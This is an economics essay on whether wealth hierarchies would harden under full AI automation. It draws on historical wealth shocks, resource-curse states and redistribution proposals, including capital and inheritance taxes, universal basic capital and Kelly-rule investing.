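Around 1950, China's Communist government took more than 40 percent of the country's farmland from landlords and rich peasants and gave it to the poor. During the Cultural Revolution (1966 to 1976), the government closed universities and many schools, and discriminated against the children of the old elite. In *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020), the economist Alberto Alesina and colleagues combined local records of the land reform with surveys that identified people whose grandparents had belonged to that elite.

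The two campaigns had largely removed the elite's advantage in the parents' generation. But the elite's grandchildren earned about 16 percent more and had about 11 percent more schooling than other people their age. They also worked longer hours and were more likely to think hard work brings success. Alesina and colleagues concluded that families had passed on knowledge and values, and that networks of relatives had survived.

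These families didn't get their estates back, but their grandchildren did better in school and at work, at a time when China had reopened its universities and was letting markets set more wages. *People versus Places* (Shiue and Keller, 2025) describes something similar after the Ming dynasty fell in 1644. Elite families persisted, and those who had suffered more destruction turned towards careers that began with the civil service examinations, although the worst-hit regions stayed worse off.

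Before the Civil War, about half of the American South's wealth consisted of legal ownership of enslaved people. Emancipation wiped out that wealth, almost everywhere without compensation to the owners. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2019) compares white households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in enslaved people. It uses census records to trace about 200,000 household heads to 1870, 350,000 sons to 1900 and 130,000 grandsons to 1940, then concentrates on families rich enough to have owned at least one enslaved person.

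In an earlier version of their 2021 paper, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson estimate that slaveholders had about 38 percent less wealth in 1870 than non-slaveholders who had been equally rich before the Civil War. In the published version, the slaveholders' sons had almost entirely recovered by 1900, and the grandsons had completely caught up by 1940.

Ager and colleagues think social networks are the most likely explanation. Former slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other former slaveholding families, especially ones that had lost less than their own. Historians have found that such ties helped families move into trade and industry. Edward Copelan, whose Georgia plantation family had lost much of its wealth, took a job as a clerk and eventually became a very successful merchant.

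The evidence for recovery is weaker than it sounds. The census no longer recorded wealth by 1900, so Ager and colleagues estimated each son's wealth from his occupation and where he lived. A son with the same job as his neighbour but a much smaller fortune would therefore seem to have recovered.

The planters had also lost only part of their property. Proposals to redistribute their land had failed by 1866, and most planters kept it. They then lobbied for laws that kept wages down by restricting the movement of the people they had enslaved. Their families' recovery was measured relative to other white Southerners. Southern families lost far more than equally rich Northern families, and about a quarter of that loss was still visible among the sons in 1900.

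Formerly enslaved people gained freedom but hardly any property. According to History News Network's *What new research on slave-owning dynasties tell us about how wealth is really handed down*, their sons never caught up with the slaveholders' sons, and most still worked on farms in 1880. The South's law and politics thus favoured families that already had land and connections, even after the war had destroyed much of their wealth.

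### When chance handed out the money

If family traits matter more than money, giving money to random families should have little lasting effect. Georgia ran something close to this experiment in 1832, when it held a lottery for land it was taking from the Cherokee. Nearly every adult white man took part, and the state drew winners for more than 18,000 parcels of 160 acres. Winners could sell their claims immediately without seeing the land.

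In *Shocking Behavior* (2015), Bleakley and Ferrie used the 1850 census to identify about 14,000 men who had been eligible, and checked their names against the published list of winners. In 1850, winners were still $748 richer than losers on average, about five years' pay for an unskilled labourer. Bleakley and Ferrie then traced about 12,000 sons to the 1870 census and 15,000 to the 1880 census, where they also found some 40,000 grandchildren.

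The winners had slightly more children than the losers but were no more likely to send them to school. Their sons were no richer in 1860 or 1870 than the losers' sons, and their grandchildren were no more likely to be literate or in school. If the winners had simply divided the prize among their children, each child would have been about $140 richer in 1870. For reasonable interest rates, the data rule out a gain that large.

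Yet in Georgia as a whole, richer parents did have richer and better-educated children. Bleakley and Ferrie conclude that much of this link came from lasting characteristics of families rather than their money. But the prize was modest, worth about as much as the typical family owned. Winning it didn't turn a farmer into a planter, let alone someone who could live on investments and hire people to manage them. The result is good evidence that a small windfall can disappear within a generation, but we can learn little from it about large fortunes.

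### What has levelled wealth before

These studies follow particular families, who can keep their rank even while inequality falls. The historian Walter Scheidel argued in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large falls in inequality have nearly always come from mass-mobilisation war, revolution, state collapse or plague. In Japan, for example, the richest 1 percent's share of income fell from about a fifth in 1938 to about 6 percent in 1945.

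Critics think he overstates the role of violence in reducing inequality. In *Richer and More Equal* (2024), the economist Daniel Waldenström argued that wealth in Western countries became more equal during the 20th century mainly because ordinary people bought homes and saved for their pensions. Wealth also became much more equal in Sweden, which fought in neither world war. The historian Guido Alfani found that the plague of 1630 in northern Italy did not reduce inequality as the Black Death had done, partly because rich families had learned to keep their estates undivided.

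Several of these levelling forces depended on the value of ordinary people's work. The Black Death made labour scarce, so survivors could demand higher wages. Under full automation, a plague would leave the machines running, and the surviving owners would have no reason to pay workers more. Governments that needed millions of soldiers also had to ask the rich for sacrifices, but a government with a robot army would not have to. Waldenström's peaceful route is no more secure, because most people paid for their homes and pensions out of wages.

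Revolution and state collapse don't depend on wages in the same way. So if Scheidel is right about the past, full automation might weaken his other levellers while leaving these two, the most violent, in place. But voters could also tax the owners peacefully, and Scheidel's examples can't rule that out for a society with far more to redistribute.

### Shares for everyone in Russia

A society might try to prevent a permanent upper class by giving everyone an equal share of its capital at the start. Russia tried this after the Soviet Union collapsed. From 1992, its government issued nearly 150 million vouchers, one for every citizen, which people could exchange for shares in state companies, put into an investment fund or sell.

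Many people sold their vouchers, often for less than $20. Inflation had just destroyed their savings, they needed cash, and they had no way to judge what a share in a Soviet factory was worth. Some investment funds disappeared with their customers' vouchers. In most companies, managers and workers could buy a majority of the shares on favourable terms, and many managers later bought out their workers.

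Czechoslovakia ran a similar programme, and investment funds collected most of the vouchers in the first round. The best-known fund manager, Viktor Kožený, promised to multiply investors' money tenfold, but his funds later lost much of their value as insiders stripped their assets.

The outcome was only partly due to people selling their vouchers too cheaply. Some of the largest Russian fortunes came from a later scheme, in 1995, when bankers lent the government money and took stakes in oil and metal companies as security. When the government didn't repay, the bankers bought the stakes cheaply in auctions they largely controlled. Even if every Russian had kept their voucher, these companies could still have gone to a few insiders.

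The voucher sales are relevant to the AI 2040 scenario, in which people might sell their claims to distant galaxies. Those people would be rich, so they wouldn't have to sell in order to eat. But they might be as bad as the voucher sellers at judging what they were selling, and the buyers might have much better information. This is one reason some proposals for sharing capital would forbid people to sell it. Such a rule would not have stopped the rigged auctions, because stopping them required a government that insiders couldn't capture.

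### What would change without wages

Most of the dispossessed families who recovered did so by working. Copelan could start again as a clerk, and the grandchildren of Chinese landlords could study and find good jobs. Suppose a rich family receives 40 percent of its income from capital and 60 percent from work. If a government confiscates its capital today, the family keeps its income from work and can begin saving again. Under full automation, it would have no income from work, so confiscation would leave it with only the same state payment as Rosa.

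A confiscated fortune might therefore be much less likely to return than in the past. Marriage could still help, but only if the other family had kept its capital. Political connections might help more, since a later government could return property to its allies. The Southern planters showed how quickly an old elite can regain influence over the law.

Without wages, talented newcomers could also no longer earn their way past rich families with less able heirs, as they did in the past. Fortunes that escaped confiscation would therefore be safer. Under full automation, a foolish heir could let an AI adviser as good as anyone else's manage everything. The Georgia result might then reverse. If the winners' families lost their gains because they lacked some skill or habit that richer families had, good advice could make up for that, and a lucky family could stay ahead for generations. Heirs could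 still overspend or refuse the advice, and governments could still tax them.

Together, these changes would make a family's rank depend more on its property and less on its abilities. They would also give governments more influence over which families keep their high rank, because families could not easily undo a redistribution of property by working.

That is an inference about how the historical cases worked, and none of them tested it. Even in Florence in 1427, most people lived by doing work that others needed. The studies also follow families across generations of about 30 years. An economy that doubled every year, as in AI 2040, would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. If some assets gained from that growth and others became worthless, the ranking of owners by wealth could change many times within a single generation.

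## Whether the majority can keep a share, within and between countries

Nearly everyone who finds a ranked society tolerable assumes that people like Rosa will keep receiving money, but wages may not provide it. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* warns that pay could fall below what it costs to stay alive. Rosa would then depend on the owners or the state, neither of which would need her work.

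### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that governments and large companies look after ordinary people because they bring in money, as workers and taxpayers, and can affect who stays in power, by voting or threatening to revolt. A government that wants more revenue builds schools and roads and keeps its courts honest, because these make its citizens more productive. Educated citizens with savings and legal rights are then better able to demand more.

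AI could give governments income that doesn't depend on their citizens' work. Drago and Laine compare this to the position of rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing what their citizens produce. Many of these states treat their citizens worse than countries with more varied economies do, a pattern known as the resource curse. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet in 2024 nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day.

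The "intelligence curse" is the same loss of incentive, with AI in place of oil. Drago and Laine expect it to be stronger, because oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil. If the company share rises toward the Saudi figure, rich countries will depend less on their people.

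Drago and Laine also argue that although parents may well continue to want human teachers, a government that gains nothing from educated workers has no financial reason to pay for schools.

Carvalho (2025) makes a similar argument from history in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. On this account, the industrial countries built welfare states to stave off socialist revolution. Once production and military strength no longer depend on population size, elites have no incentive to support a basic income and may want to undo older reforms such as public education. Carvalho describes this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

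### What oil states can tell us

Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under one autocrat. Between 1995 and 2014, both earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed in extreme poverty while the president's circle took the oil money.

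Resource income doesn't determine how a government treats its people. Drago and Laine use a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think rulers provide welfare when they fear a popular revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect anyone after AGI. A government with advanced AI could spot a revolt before it began and defeat it with drones, and a ruler who had made concessions could always return to repression.

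Norway is the best counterexample. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person, and the whole population has benefited. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. A 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway's path, which Drago and Laine call narrow, would be hard for a poor dictatorship to follow, but a rich democracy would already be on it when AI arrived.

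Political scientists also disagree about how general the resource curse is. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that its political effects may exist only in certain periods, such as after the oil price rises of the 1970s, or only in certain places. The United States and Canada industrialised partly on resource income and stayed democratic, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

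None of these countries fully tests this, because all of them still needed many of their people. Even Norway gets only about 30 percent of its government revenue from oil. The comparison shows that good institutions can survive a large income from something other than work, but nobody has seen whether they survive when that is the only income.

### Why the payments might continue

Trammell and Ho point out that rich countries already support millions of people whose work has little market value, such as the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly. In their account, each rich person pays taxes partly because the others would punish anyone who didn't. The others fund the courts that impose the punishment, and would be punished themselves if they stopped. This arrangement doesn't require the people who receive the money to be productive.

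Rosa can vote, as pensioners can, but she might lack other advantages they have, so their example may be only partly reassuring. Pensioners can say that they paid in while they worked. Most taxpayers also have parents and expect to grow old themselves, but an owner of robot factories will never expect to be in Rosa's position.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objected in June 2026 that the idea of a permanent underclass ignores law and democracy. The political analyst Anton Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay in Asterisk magazine, that the people who fear becoming an underclass still hold considerable political power, and that the American government could tax the AI companies, take them over or stop them. Companies and moderate politicians therefore have good reason to offer voters something.

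It is less clear whether voters will use this power in time. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay on the newsletter Free Systems, argues that people generally have to extract a social contract from the powerful, and that AI companies can't hand one down to a public that hasn't decided what it wants. It found anxiety among American voters but no populist backlash yet. Workers have the most leverage while the economy still needs them, but that is also when they have the least reason to demand a replacement for their wages.

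Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier after full automation, as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer have to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work. Voters also tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than income from work. In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Borretti accepts that democracies might survive even if they no longer need their voters, but considers such democracies fragile because they would continue mostly out of inertia.

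According to one theory, democracy spread because industrial workers could halt the economy. Trammell and Patel reply that people can also have power by being able to disrupt things, even if nobody needs them. Society would have to create this kind of power on purpose. They compare it to physical fitness, which used to come from work and now requires going to the gym.

Their example was the growing ability of ordinary people to cause havoc, for instance with engineered viruses. Someone who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* objected in a comment on their essay that a virus kills people but does little harm to a state that runs on machines, and that if the threat did work, the state would see a large, free population as a danger and try to reduce it. This is a convincing objection to relying on weapons, but a weaker one to giving people some control over the machines.

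### How much control to give people

Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals by how much control over capital they give to citizens. The last column adds the most obvious way in which each could fail:

| Proposal | What citizens control | How the income could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | The owners change their minds |
| Universal basic income | Their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate firms | A government cuts the payment, or firms move abroad |
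| Sovereign wealth fund | Their votes for a government that is also a shareholder | A government keeps the dividends |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, with dividends and perhaps voting rights | A government seizes the shares |
| Universal basic capital with shut-off devices | Shares, and a device to direct, stop or destroy particular machines | A government disables the devices first |

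A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned pool of investments. It gives citizens more protection than a basic income because the fund, as a shareholder, receives dividends wherever a company moves. But the government still decides how much of the money reaches citizens. Alaska's oil fund pays every resident a yearly dividend, and in 2016 the governor cut it by about half. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year.

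Trammell and Ho admit that the ranking isn't perfect. A democratic government that used all its votes as a large shareholder might have more influence over companies than millions of people with a few shares each would.

They also give reasons why the state shouldn't just hand out cash and let people buy shares if they want security. People used to living on wages may save too little. If only a few people own most of the wealth, they could use armies of self-copying drones to dominate everyone else, so widespread ownership protects even people who own little. A state fund may also get better returns than small investors.

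The shut-off devices are meant to replace the strike. Trammell and Ho know that the idea sounds cartoonish and that building ways to destroy vital infrastructure would be immensely risky. They offer it mainly to show how far control could go.

Even if the devices worked, their power could fade quickly. Suppose citizens can stop 20 percent of all machines, and the total number of machines doubles every year. If the new machines lack the devices, citizens can stop only about 0.6 percent of all machines after five years. The rule would have to cover every new machine, and the owners would have a reason to oppose it.

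### Taxing capital and inheritances

All of these proposals except philanthropy need money or shares from somewhere. Suppose a flat tax collects a fraction u of all income, and the government pays it out equally. Then:

Gini after redistribution = (1 − u) × Gini before

If full automation pushed the income Gini to 0.95, redistributing a quarter of all income would lower it to 0.71. Returning to 0.42, today's American figure before redistribution, would require redistributing about 56 percent of all income.

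A flat tax also lets the gap between owners widen. Trammell and Patel therefore favour Piketty's remedy, a tax on capital whose rate rises with wealth. Suppose again that one fortune grows by 27 percent a year and another by 24 percent. An extra wealth tax of about 2.4 percent a year on the faster-growing fortune would keep the ratio between them constant, if its owner kept saving as before.

The tax would slow growth. When machines build machines, the economy grows faster the more the machines' owners save. If owners earned a 30 percent return a year and the tax led them to save 80 percent of it instead of 90 percent, after ten years the economy would be about a fifth smaller than without the tax, but still more than eight times its original size. Trammell and Patel think the loss would be worth accepting if people want to limit inequality.

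A flat tax on spending, with the revenue shared out equally, would avoid this drawback because it doesn't penalise saving. But it would also let capital become ever more concentrated, since the most patient owners would pay very little until they or their heirs spent the money.

Trammell and Patel see particular promise in taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones. People care less about money for their heirs than about money for themselves, and about half of what they leave is money they would have spent had they lived as long as they planned for. An inheritance tax should therefore do less to discourage saving than a yearly tax would. In the example of the two fortunes, a tax of about 51 percent on the larger one every 30 years would undo its extra growth.

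Redistribution through inheritance only works if owners die and leave their wealth to heirs. If medicine ends ageing, or fortunes pass into trusts and foundations that last forever, there may be nothing to inherit. American foundations must spend about 5 percent of their assets each year, but a foundation earning 30 percent would still grow by about a quarter. Trammell and Patel suggest requiring everyone to spend a minimum share of their wealth, which would stop the fortunes of persistent savers from outgrowing everyone else's.

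### Why capital is hard to tax

Owners can move their investments to another country much more easily than workers can move their families. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to widen this difference.

Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. The investor leaves existing machines where they are but puts all new investment in the other country. At a return of 5 percent, it takes most of a decade before the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one. At 100 percent, it takes less than a year.

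Machines that need no workers can also operate almost anywhere, including uninhabited places, international waters and space. Today's tax havens have small economies because they have few people, so larger countries can easily put pressure on them. In 2010 the United States passed a law imposing a 30 percent tax on payments from America to foreign banks that did not report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. A tax haven with robot factories might outgrow all the countries that wanted to punish it.

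Trammell and Patel conclude that a lasting tax on capital would require global agreement. They hope AI could help by detecting countries that cheat and making threats to punish them more believable, but they call this hope tenuous.

Nobody can move land abroad or produce less of it, which seems to make it ideal to tax, but a tax can't raise more than the land earns. All natural resources together earn about 5 percent of world income, so taxing away all of that income and sharing it equally would lower a Gini coefficient of 0.95 only to about 0.90. In a much richer economy, the payments could still end poverty, but they would barely change anyone's rank. Such a tax could reduce inequality much further only if land and energy came to earn a much larger share of income.

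Garman's 2025 proposal for a public fund, which Growiec and colleagues describe in their survey of policies, would require large firms to contribute according to how much they sell in a country. A firm could avoid paying only by giving up its customers there, not by moving its machines abroad.

### Two attempts to model the policies

Growiec and colleagues compare the proposals in a simple model where production needs both hardware, such as robots and computers, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. Neither is much use without the other. AI software can spread to every available computer, so once it can do all the thinking, hardware becomes the scarce input and its owners eventually receive nearly all income.

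In this model, universal basic capital reliably reduces income inequality whether AI can do some essential tasks or all of them, and so does a basic income funded by a tax on capital. The permits for robots and computers in *AI 2040* work much like the capital tax, but may be harder to evade because companies have to buy them before they build. Taxes on land, energy and consumption have weaker or less certain effects.

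A "token tax", which charges companies for using AI models, could at first help the majority keep a share of income because few people own those models. It stops helping as income shifts from software to hardware.

Universal basic capital is the only policy Growiec and colleagues list that changes who owns capital. A basic income has to keep growing with income from capital. If it started at 10 percent of average income and stayed fixed while the economy grew by 27 percent a year, it would be worth less than 1 percent of average income after ten years. Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for slower increases.

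The model ranks policies but makes no numerical forecasts. It also leaves out how people would react to the taxes, which is the source of most of the practical difficulty.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) does include some of these reactions. It simulates 2,000 people over 600 periods. In the simulation, wealth becomes concentrated because some people persistently earn higher returns than others. People respond to a wealth tax by hiding assets or moving them abroad, about as much as studies of existing wealth taxes suggest.

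Without any government, the Gini coefficient for wealth settles at about 0.63. An income tax that funds a basic income lowers it only to 0.58, because it leaves existing fortunes in place. A wealth tax of 2 percent a year lowers it to 0.15, with most of the effect coming from the first percentage point. A 5 percent tax reduces inequality no further and drives more wealth abroad. Taxes also have to raise enough to pay for the basic income. A state that relied on a 15 percent income tax to fund one ran up debt without limit.

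Wossnig warns that the figures for the wealth tax are an upper limit. The simulation assumes that the state takes shares at their accounting value and that this never lowers their price. It also assumes that moving capital abroad stays as hard as it is today, which Trammell and Patel doubt. Over time, the state comes to own most of the capital in the economy. People end up with similar fortunes, but they are in much the same position as citizens with a sovereign wealth fund.

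The results change if foreigners own the AI. Wossnig uses Britain as the example. British firms pay an American or Chinese AI company licence fees worth about 13 percent of national output. They deduct the fees from their profits, so corporate tax misses them. The foreign company uses the money to buy British assets:

| Policy | Revenue, as a share of output | Share of domestic capital in foreign hands at the end |
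|---|---|---|
| No tax on AI or robots | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on fees leaving the country, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

A tax on residents' wealth can't reach this foreign owner. The 69 percent figure is much less certain than the ranking of the policies. Wossnig assumed the size of the fees, and in this version the foreign company can spend its earnings only on British assets, although a real one could also buy British goods. The 30 percent tax is higher than most tax treaties allow.

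Growiec and colleagues find that a tax on AI itself eventually becomes useless, while Wossnig finds that a levy on AI revenue is one of the few things that work. Their results differ because they make different assumptions about competition. In Growiec and colleagues' model, AI software becomes so abundant that it earns almost nothing, whereas in Wossnig's, a few companies can keep charging far more than their costs. If cheap rival AI systems stay close behind the best ones, Growiec and colleagues' assumption is more realistic. Wossnig's model economy also never quite reaches full automation, so it may be a better guide to a long transition than to Rosa's world.

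### Shares that nobody can sell

Any plan that gives everyone capital has to deal with people selling it, as many Russians sold their vouchers. Growiec and colleagues think universal basic capital would lose its effect on inequality unless the law prevented people from transferring their holdings. The critic of the *AI 2040* epilogue wants the same rule for galaxies, so that people could not sell their share, borrow against it or lease it out for a thousand years. Americans already can't sign away their Social Security benefits, and most countries forbid people to sell their organs.

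The main objection to banning the sale of shares is that it blocks trades that would benefit both sides. Someone who would rather have a house by the sea than a galaxy has to keep the galaxy. A defender of the ban replies that people may not sell themselves into slavery either, and that how long people can live depends on the galaxies they own. This is a strong reason to protect enough of each share for a long life, but a weaker reason to forbid selling the rest.

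A ban on sales also guarantees people a minimum holding without limiting how much capital others can accumulate. Suppose the public holds 20 percent of all capital in unsellable shares and spends all the income from them, while other owners' capital grows by 27 percent a year. After ten years, the public's shares would be about 2 percent of the total. To keep its 20 percent, the public would have to reinvest at the same rate as private owners or receive new shares every year. Shares in galaxies would not be diluted this way, because nobody can make more galaxies.

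Staged allocation would leave most resources without an owner for now. The AI Futures Project suggested releasing part of space now, more after a century, and more again after a millennium. The critic's version would hand out everything within 1,000 light-years first, then use a future competition or civic process to allocate each further shell, 1,000 light-years thick. The first shell beyond the initial region contains seven times as much space as that region, so later generations would control far more than the first. They could also correct the first generation's mistakes.

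Readers objected that people could win the later rounds by copying themselves. If each person gets an equal share, someone with a thousand loyal copies gets a thousand shares. The critic would count all the copies as one person, but this doesn't deal with people who have many children and raise them to be loyal. Trammell and Patel see a similar problem on Earth, where the future could belong to whoever had the most children if governments permanently capped inequality.

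Staging also requires the later rounds to take place, and the winners of the first round might by then be powerful enough to cancel the second. Staging therefore works best when the early shares are small or equal, but it is also least needed in those cases.

### Countries without the machines

Suppose Rosa has a cousin, Elena, in a country with few machines and no AI companies. If American voters tax the owners of AI, Rosa benefits, but Elena has no vote in America and her own government has little to tax.

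For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Poor countries have many workers who produce little because they lack equipment and know-how, so a new factory raises output a great deal. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 2021 that this catching up would end once capital could easily replace labour, because a company would gain nothing from low wages if its factory had no workers.

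A country with a fifth of a rich country's income per person would catch up in about 80 years if it grew two percentage points faster. If both grew at the same rate, it would stay at a fifth. Trammell and Patel expect something close to the second case under full automation, with each country's relative income depending on how much capital per person it had at the start.

Natural resources would help some countries. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But natural resources account for only a small share of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

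Leicht thinks even fairly rich countries without leading AI companies could end up on a "permanent periphery". The protections Americans can count on are mostly domestic. Their government can tax the AI companies and has a say in who gets to use their best systems. In April 2026, Anthropic first released its Mythos model to a small group that included no firms or governments outside the United States. A two-month delay for everyone else might matter little once, but the effects could add up if it happened with every new model.

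He worries most about countries that respond by trying to be self-sufficient. A government might require its offices to use a domestic AI model that is worse than the American ones. Firms that depend on the domestic model then become less competitive and need protection too, until much of the economy is protected. Life there could keep improving at the old pace, so people might not notice the problem for years. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries and then returned to world markets, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world, while a country that shuts out the best AI would be growing more slowly.

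Leicht recommends trading for access instead. American companies need places to put data centres, and other countries could offer land and electricity in return for guaranteed use of the AI. They could also specialise in things the AI economy depends on, such as the Dutch machines that make advanced chips, Korean memory chips, or German and Japanese manufacturing. He admits that none of these positions would last forever. Under full automation, AI could presumably learn to make the Dutch machines.

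*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that such countries build advanced AI together, as European countries did with Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN. Leicht doubts that they could catch up, because the leaders' money, chips and AI-assisted research keep increasing their lead. But unlike a trade agreement, a joint project would give its members part ownership of the AI, and America couldn't cut them off from it. Both plans assume that a country has money or useful assets to contribute, and Elena's country may have neither.

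Elena might then depend on foreign generosity. In 2024, rich donor countries gave about 0.33 percent of their national income in official aid, a tiny fraction of what they redistribute among their own citizens. Extending the $25,000 dividend that *AI 2040* proposes for Americans to everyone on Earth would cost about $200 trillion a year, more than the world now produces. Rapid growth could make that affordable, but American voters would still have to choose to pay it. Giving every living person an equal claim on space would be a rare exception, because Elena would receive as much as anyone in California.

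Today many people multiply their income by migrating to a richer country, and those countries admit some of them because they need workers. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that this reason for admitting them will disappear along with the value of human labour. Each new citizen would also have a claim on the national payment, so existing citizens would have a financial reason to keep newcomers out.

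Drago and Laine warn that the result could look like a "global caste system based on country of birth". The phrase is more accurate for the world as a whole than for Rosa's society, where her grandchildren could legally buy a data centre if they somehow found the money. But most people get their citizenship from their parents or place of birth, and Elena's grandchildren could not legally change theirs without another country's permission.

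## What movement between ranks would look like without wages

Rosa's grandchildren face no legal barrier like the one Elena's face, but they have no wages to help them move up. Suppose machines do all the work, nobody seizes anyone's property, and the state keeps paying everyone a basic income. Rosa's grandchildren could still save, gamble, marry an owner or win an election, though most of these routes would move very few people or move them very slowly. *The permanent underclass*, an online essay, concludes that class hierarchies would stay static under these conditions, which is a little too strong.

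### Saving

At the earlier growth rates of 27 and 24 percent a year, a thriftier family would need about 290 years to catch one that started a thousand times richer. Most people would start much further behind the world's billionaires. Gioino (2026), in *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide*, put their combined wealth at $15.1 trillion, or almost $4 billion each. At the same growth rates, a thriftier family that started with $20,000 would need about 500 years to catch the average billionaire.

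*Diversification and limited information in the Kelly game* (2008) includes the economist Harry Markowitz's observation that a penny growing at 6.01 percent a year eventually overtakes a million dollars growing at 6 percent. This would take about 195,000 years.

Anyone with a basic income could save, and saving could make them much richer. But in Alexander's example on Astral Codex Ten, someone who invests half of a $50,000 payment during a thousandfold boom ends up with $25 million, while a former billionaire has $1 trillion, or 40,000 times as much. If the payment stays at $50,000, someone who starts a year later invests the same $25,000 when the billionaire already has $1 trillion, and ends up with one 40-millionth of his fortune.

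Saving works better if the payment grows with the economy. Suppose it lets Rosa's granddaughter save 1 percent of average wealth per person every year. If her savings then grow as fast as that average, they will equal it after 100 years. If a few families own nearly everything, that would put her above almost everybody else, though still far below those families.

Borrowing could speed up movement between ranks, because money invested earlier has longer to grow. A young person might borrow against decades of future payments and invest it all at once. But Trammell and Ho mention that governments might restrict such borrowing to stop people from impoverishing themselves, which would also prevent people from using it to move up.

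### Risk and the Kelly rule

People in a hurry could take more risk. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly of Bell Labs worked out in the 1950s, gives the amount of risk that makes money grow fastest in the long run. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, explain it with a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. A player starts with $25 and can bet any part of it on each flip. If she always bets a fraction f of her money on heads, then in a typical run her money multiplies with each flip by:

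(1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4

This is highest when f is 20 percent. For any bet that pays even money, the rule is to stake 2p − 1 of what one has, where p is the chance of winning. After 300 flips, with no limit on winnings, the results would be:

| Share bet on each flip | Typical result | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,300 | $9,500 |
| 20% | $10,500 | $3.2 million |
| 40% | $12 | $266 billion |
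| 100% | $0 | $14 trillion trillion |

The averages keep rising because of extremely lucky players who almost certainly don't exist. The last average depends entirely on somebody winning all 300 flips. A typical player who bets 40 percent each time loses about half her money, even though every bet is in her favour.

People are bad at choosing how much to bet. Haghani and Dewey had 61 people, mostly students of economics and finance or young finance professionals, bet real money on coin flips, with a maximum prize of $250. They calculated that a player who bet a steady 10 to 20 percent of their money on each flip would reach the maximum about 95 percent of the time. Only 21 percent of the players reached it, 28 percent went bust, and 18 people bet everything on a single flip.

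Small differences in how people bet compound just as small differences in saving do. After 3,000 flips, a typical player who bets 20 percent has more than 4 million times as much as one who bets 10 percent. The cautious player also grows rich, but her share of their combined wealth is close to zero. Algoet and Cover (1988) proved in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* that no other strategy can keep beating the Kelly rule by an exponentially growing margin, whatever the market does.

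Trammell and Patel argue that in a society where everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, the people who invest roughly by the Kelly rule will almost certainly end up with almost everything. If rich people also have access to better investments, the eventual winners will come only from those who were richest at the start.

Giving everyone good advice would prevent that takeover, but it would also stop people from changing ranks. *Relative growth optimal strategies in an asset market game* (2019) covers the case in which every investor uses the strategy that is best for relative growth, where their relative wealth stays constant. When Wossnig raised the spread of returns between simulated households from 3 to 7 percentage points, the share of wealth held by the richest 1 percent rose from about 12 to 39 percent. If everyone had an equally good AI adviser, much of that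 spread might disappear, along with the chance of getting ahead through a lucky run.

It is also hard to catch up with a richer investor who follows the Kelly rule. Garivaltis (2018), in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios for Jump Diffusions*, shows that if someone starts with the same sum as a Kelly investor, the expected ratio of her wealth to the Kelly investor's is never above 1. So someone who starts with a thousandth as much, and adds no new savings, has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of having caught up on any given date. She can reach that maximum by staking everything on a fair lottery that pays 1,000 times the stake and, if she wins, following the Kelly rule herself.

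Trammell and Patel advise people who want a large share of the future, and are not yet among the richest, to take unusual risks. They warn that such people will probably go broke, but say that taking these risks is their only hope of catching up.

That advice suits someone who cares only about reaching the top. Lo, Orr and Zhang (2018), in *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion*, studied an investor who instead wants the largest expected share of wealth. If the richer investor follows the Kelly rule, the poorer one should too. If the richer one is slightly bolder or more cautious than the rule, the poorer one should deviate from it in the opposite direction.

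A basic income would make gambling less ruinous, since losers would still get their monthly payment. But very few people could rise this way. If a million people each staked $20,000 in a fair lottery with prizes of $1 billion, 20 would win and 999,980 would lose their savings. A lottery that kept half the stakes would produce only ten winners.

### Inheritance, trusts and marriage

When wages no longer matter, Trammell and Patel expect a child's eventual wealth to depend almost entirely on how much the parents own per child and how much of it they pass on. For a fortune that parents divide equally after 30 years:

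wealth per heir = original fortune × (1 + growth rate)^30 / number of heirs

If a fortune grows 5 percent a year for 30 years and is then split among four heirs, each gets about 1.08 times the original amount. At 24 percent, each gets about 159 times the original, so having many children would no longer make a rich family poor.

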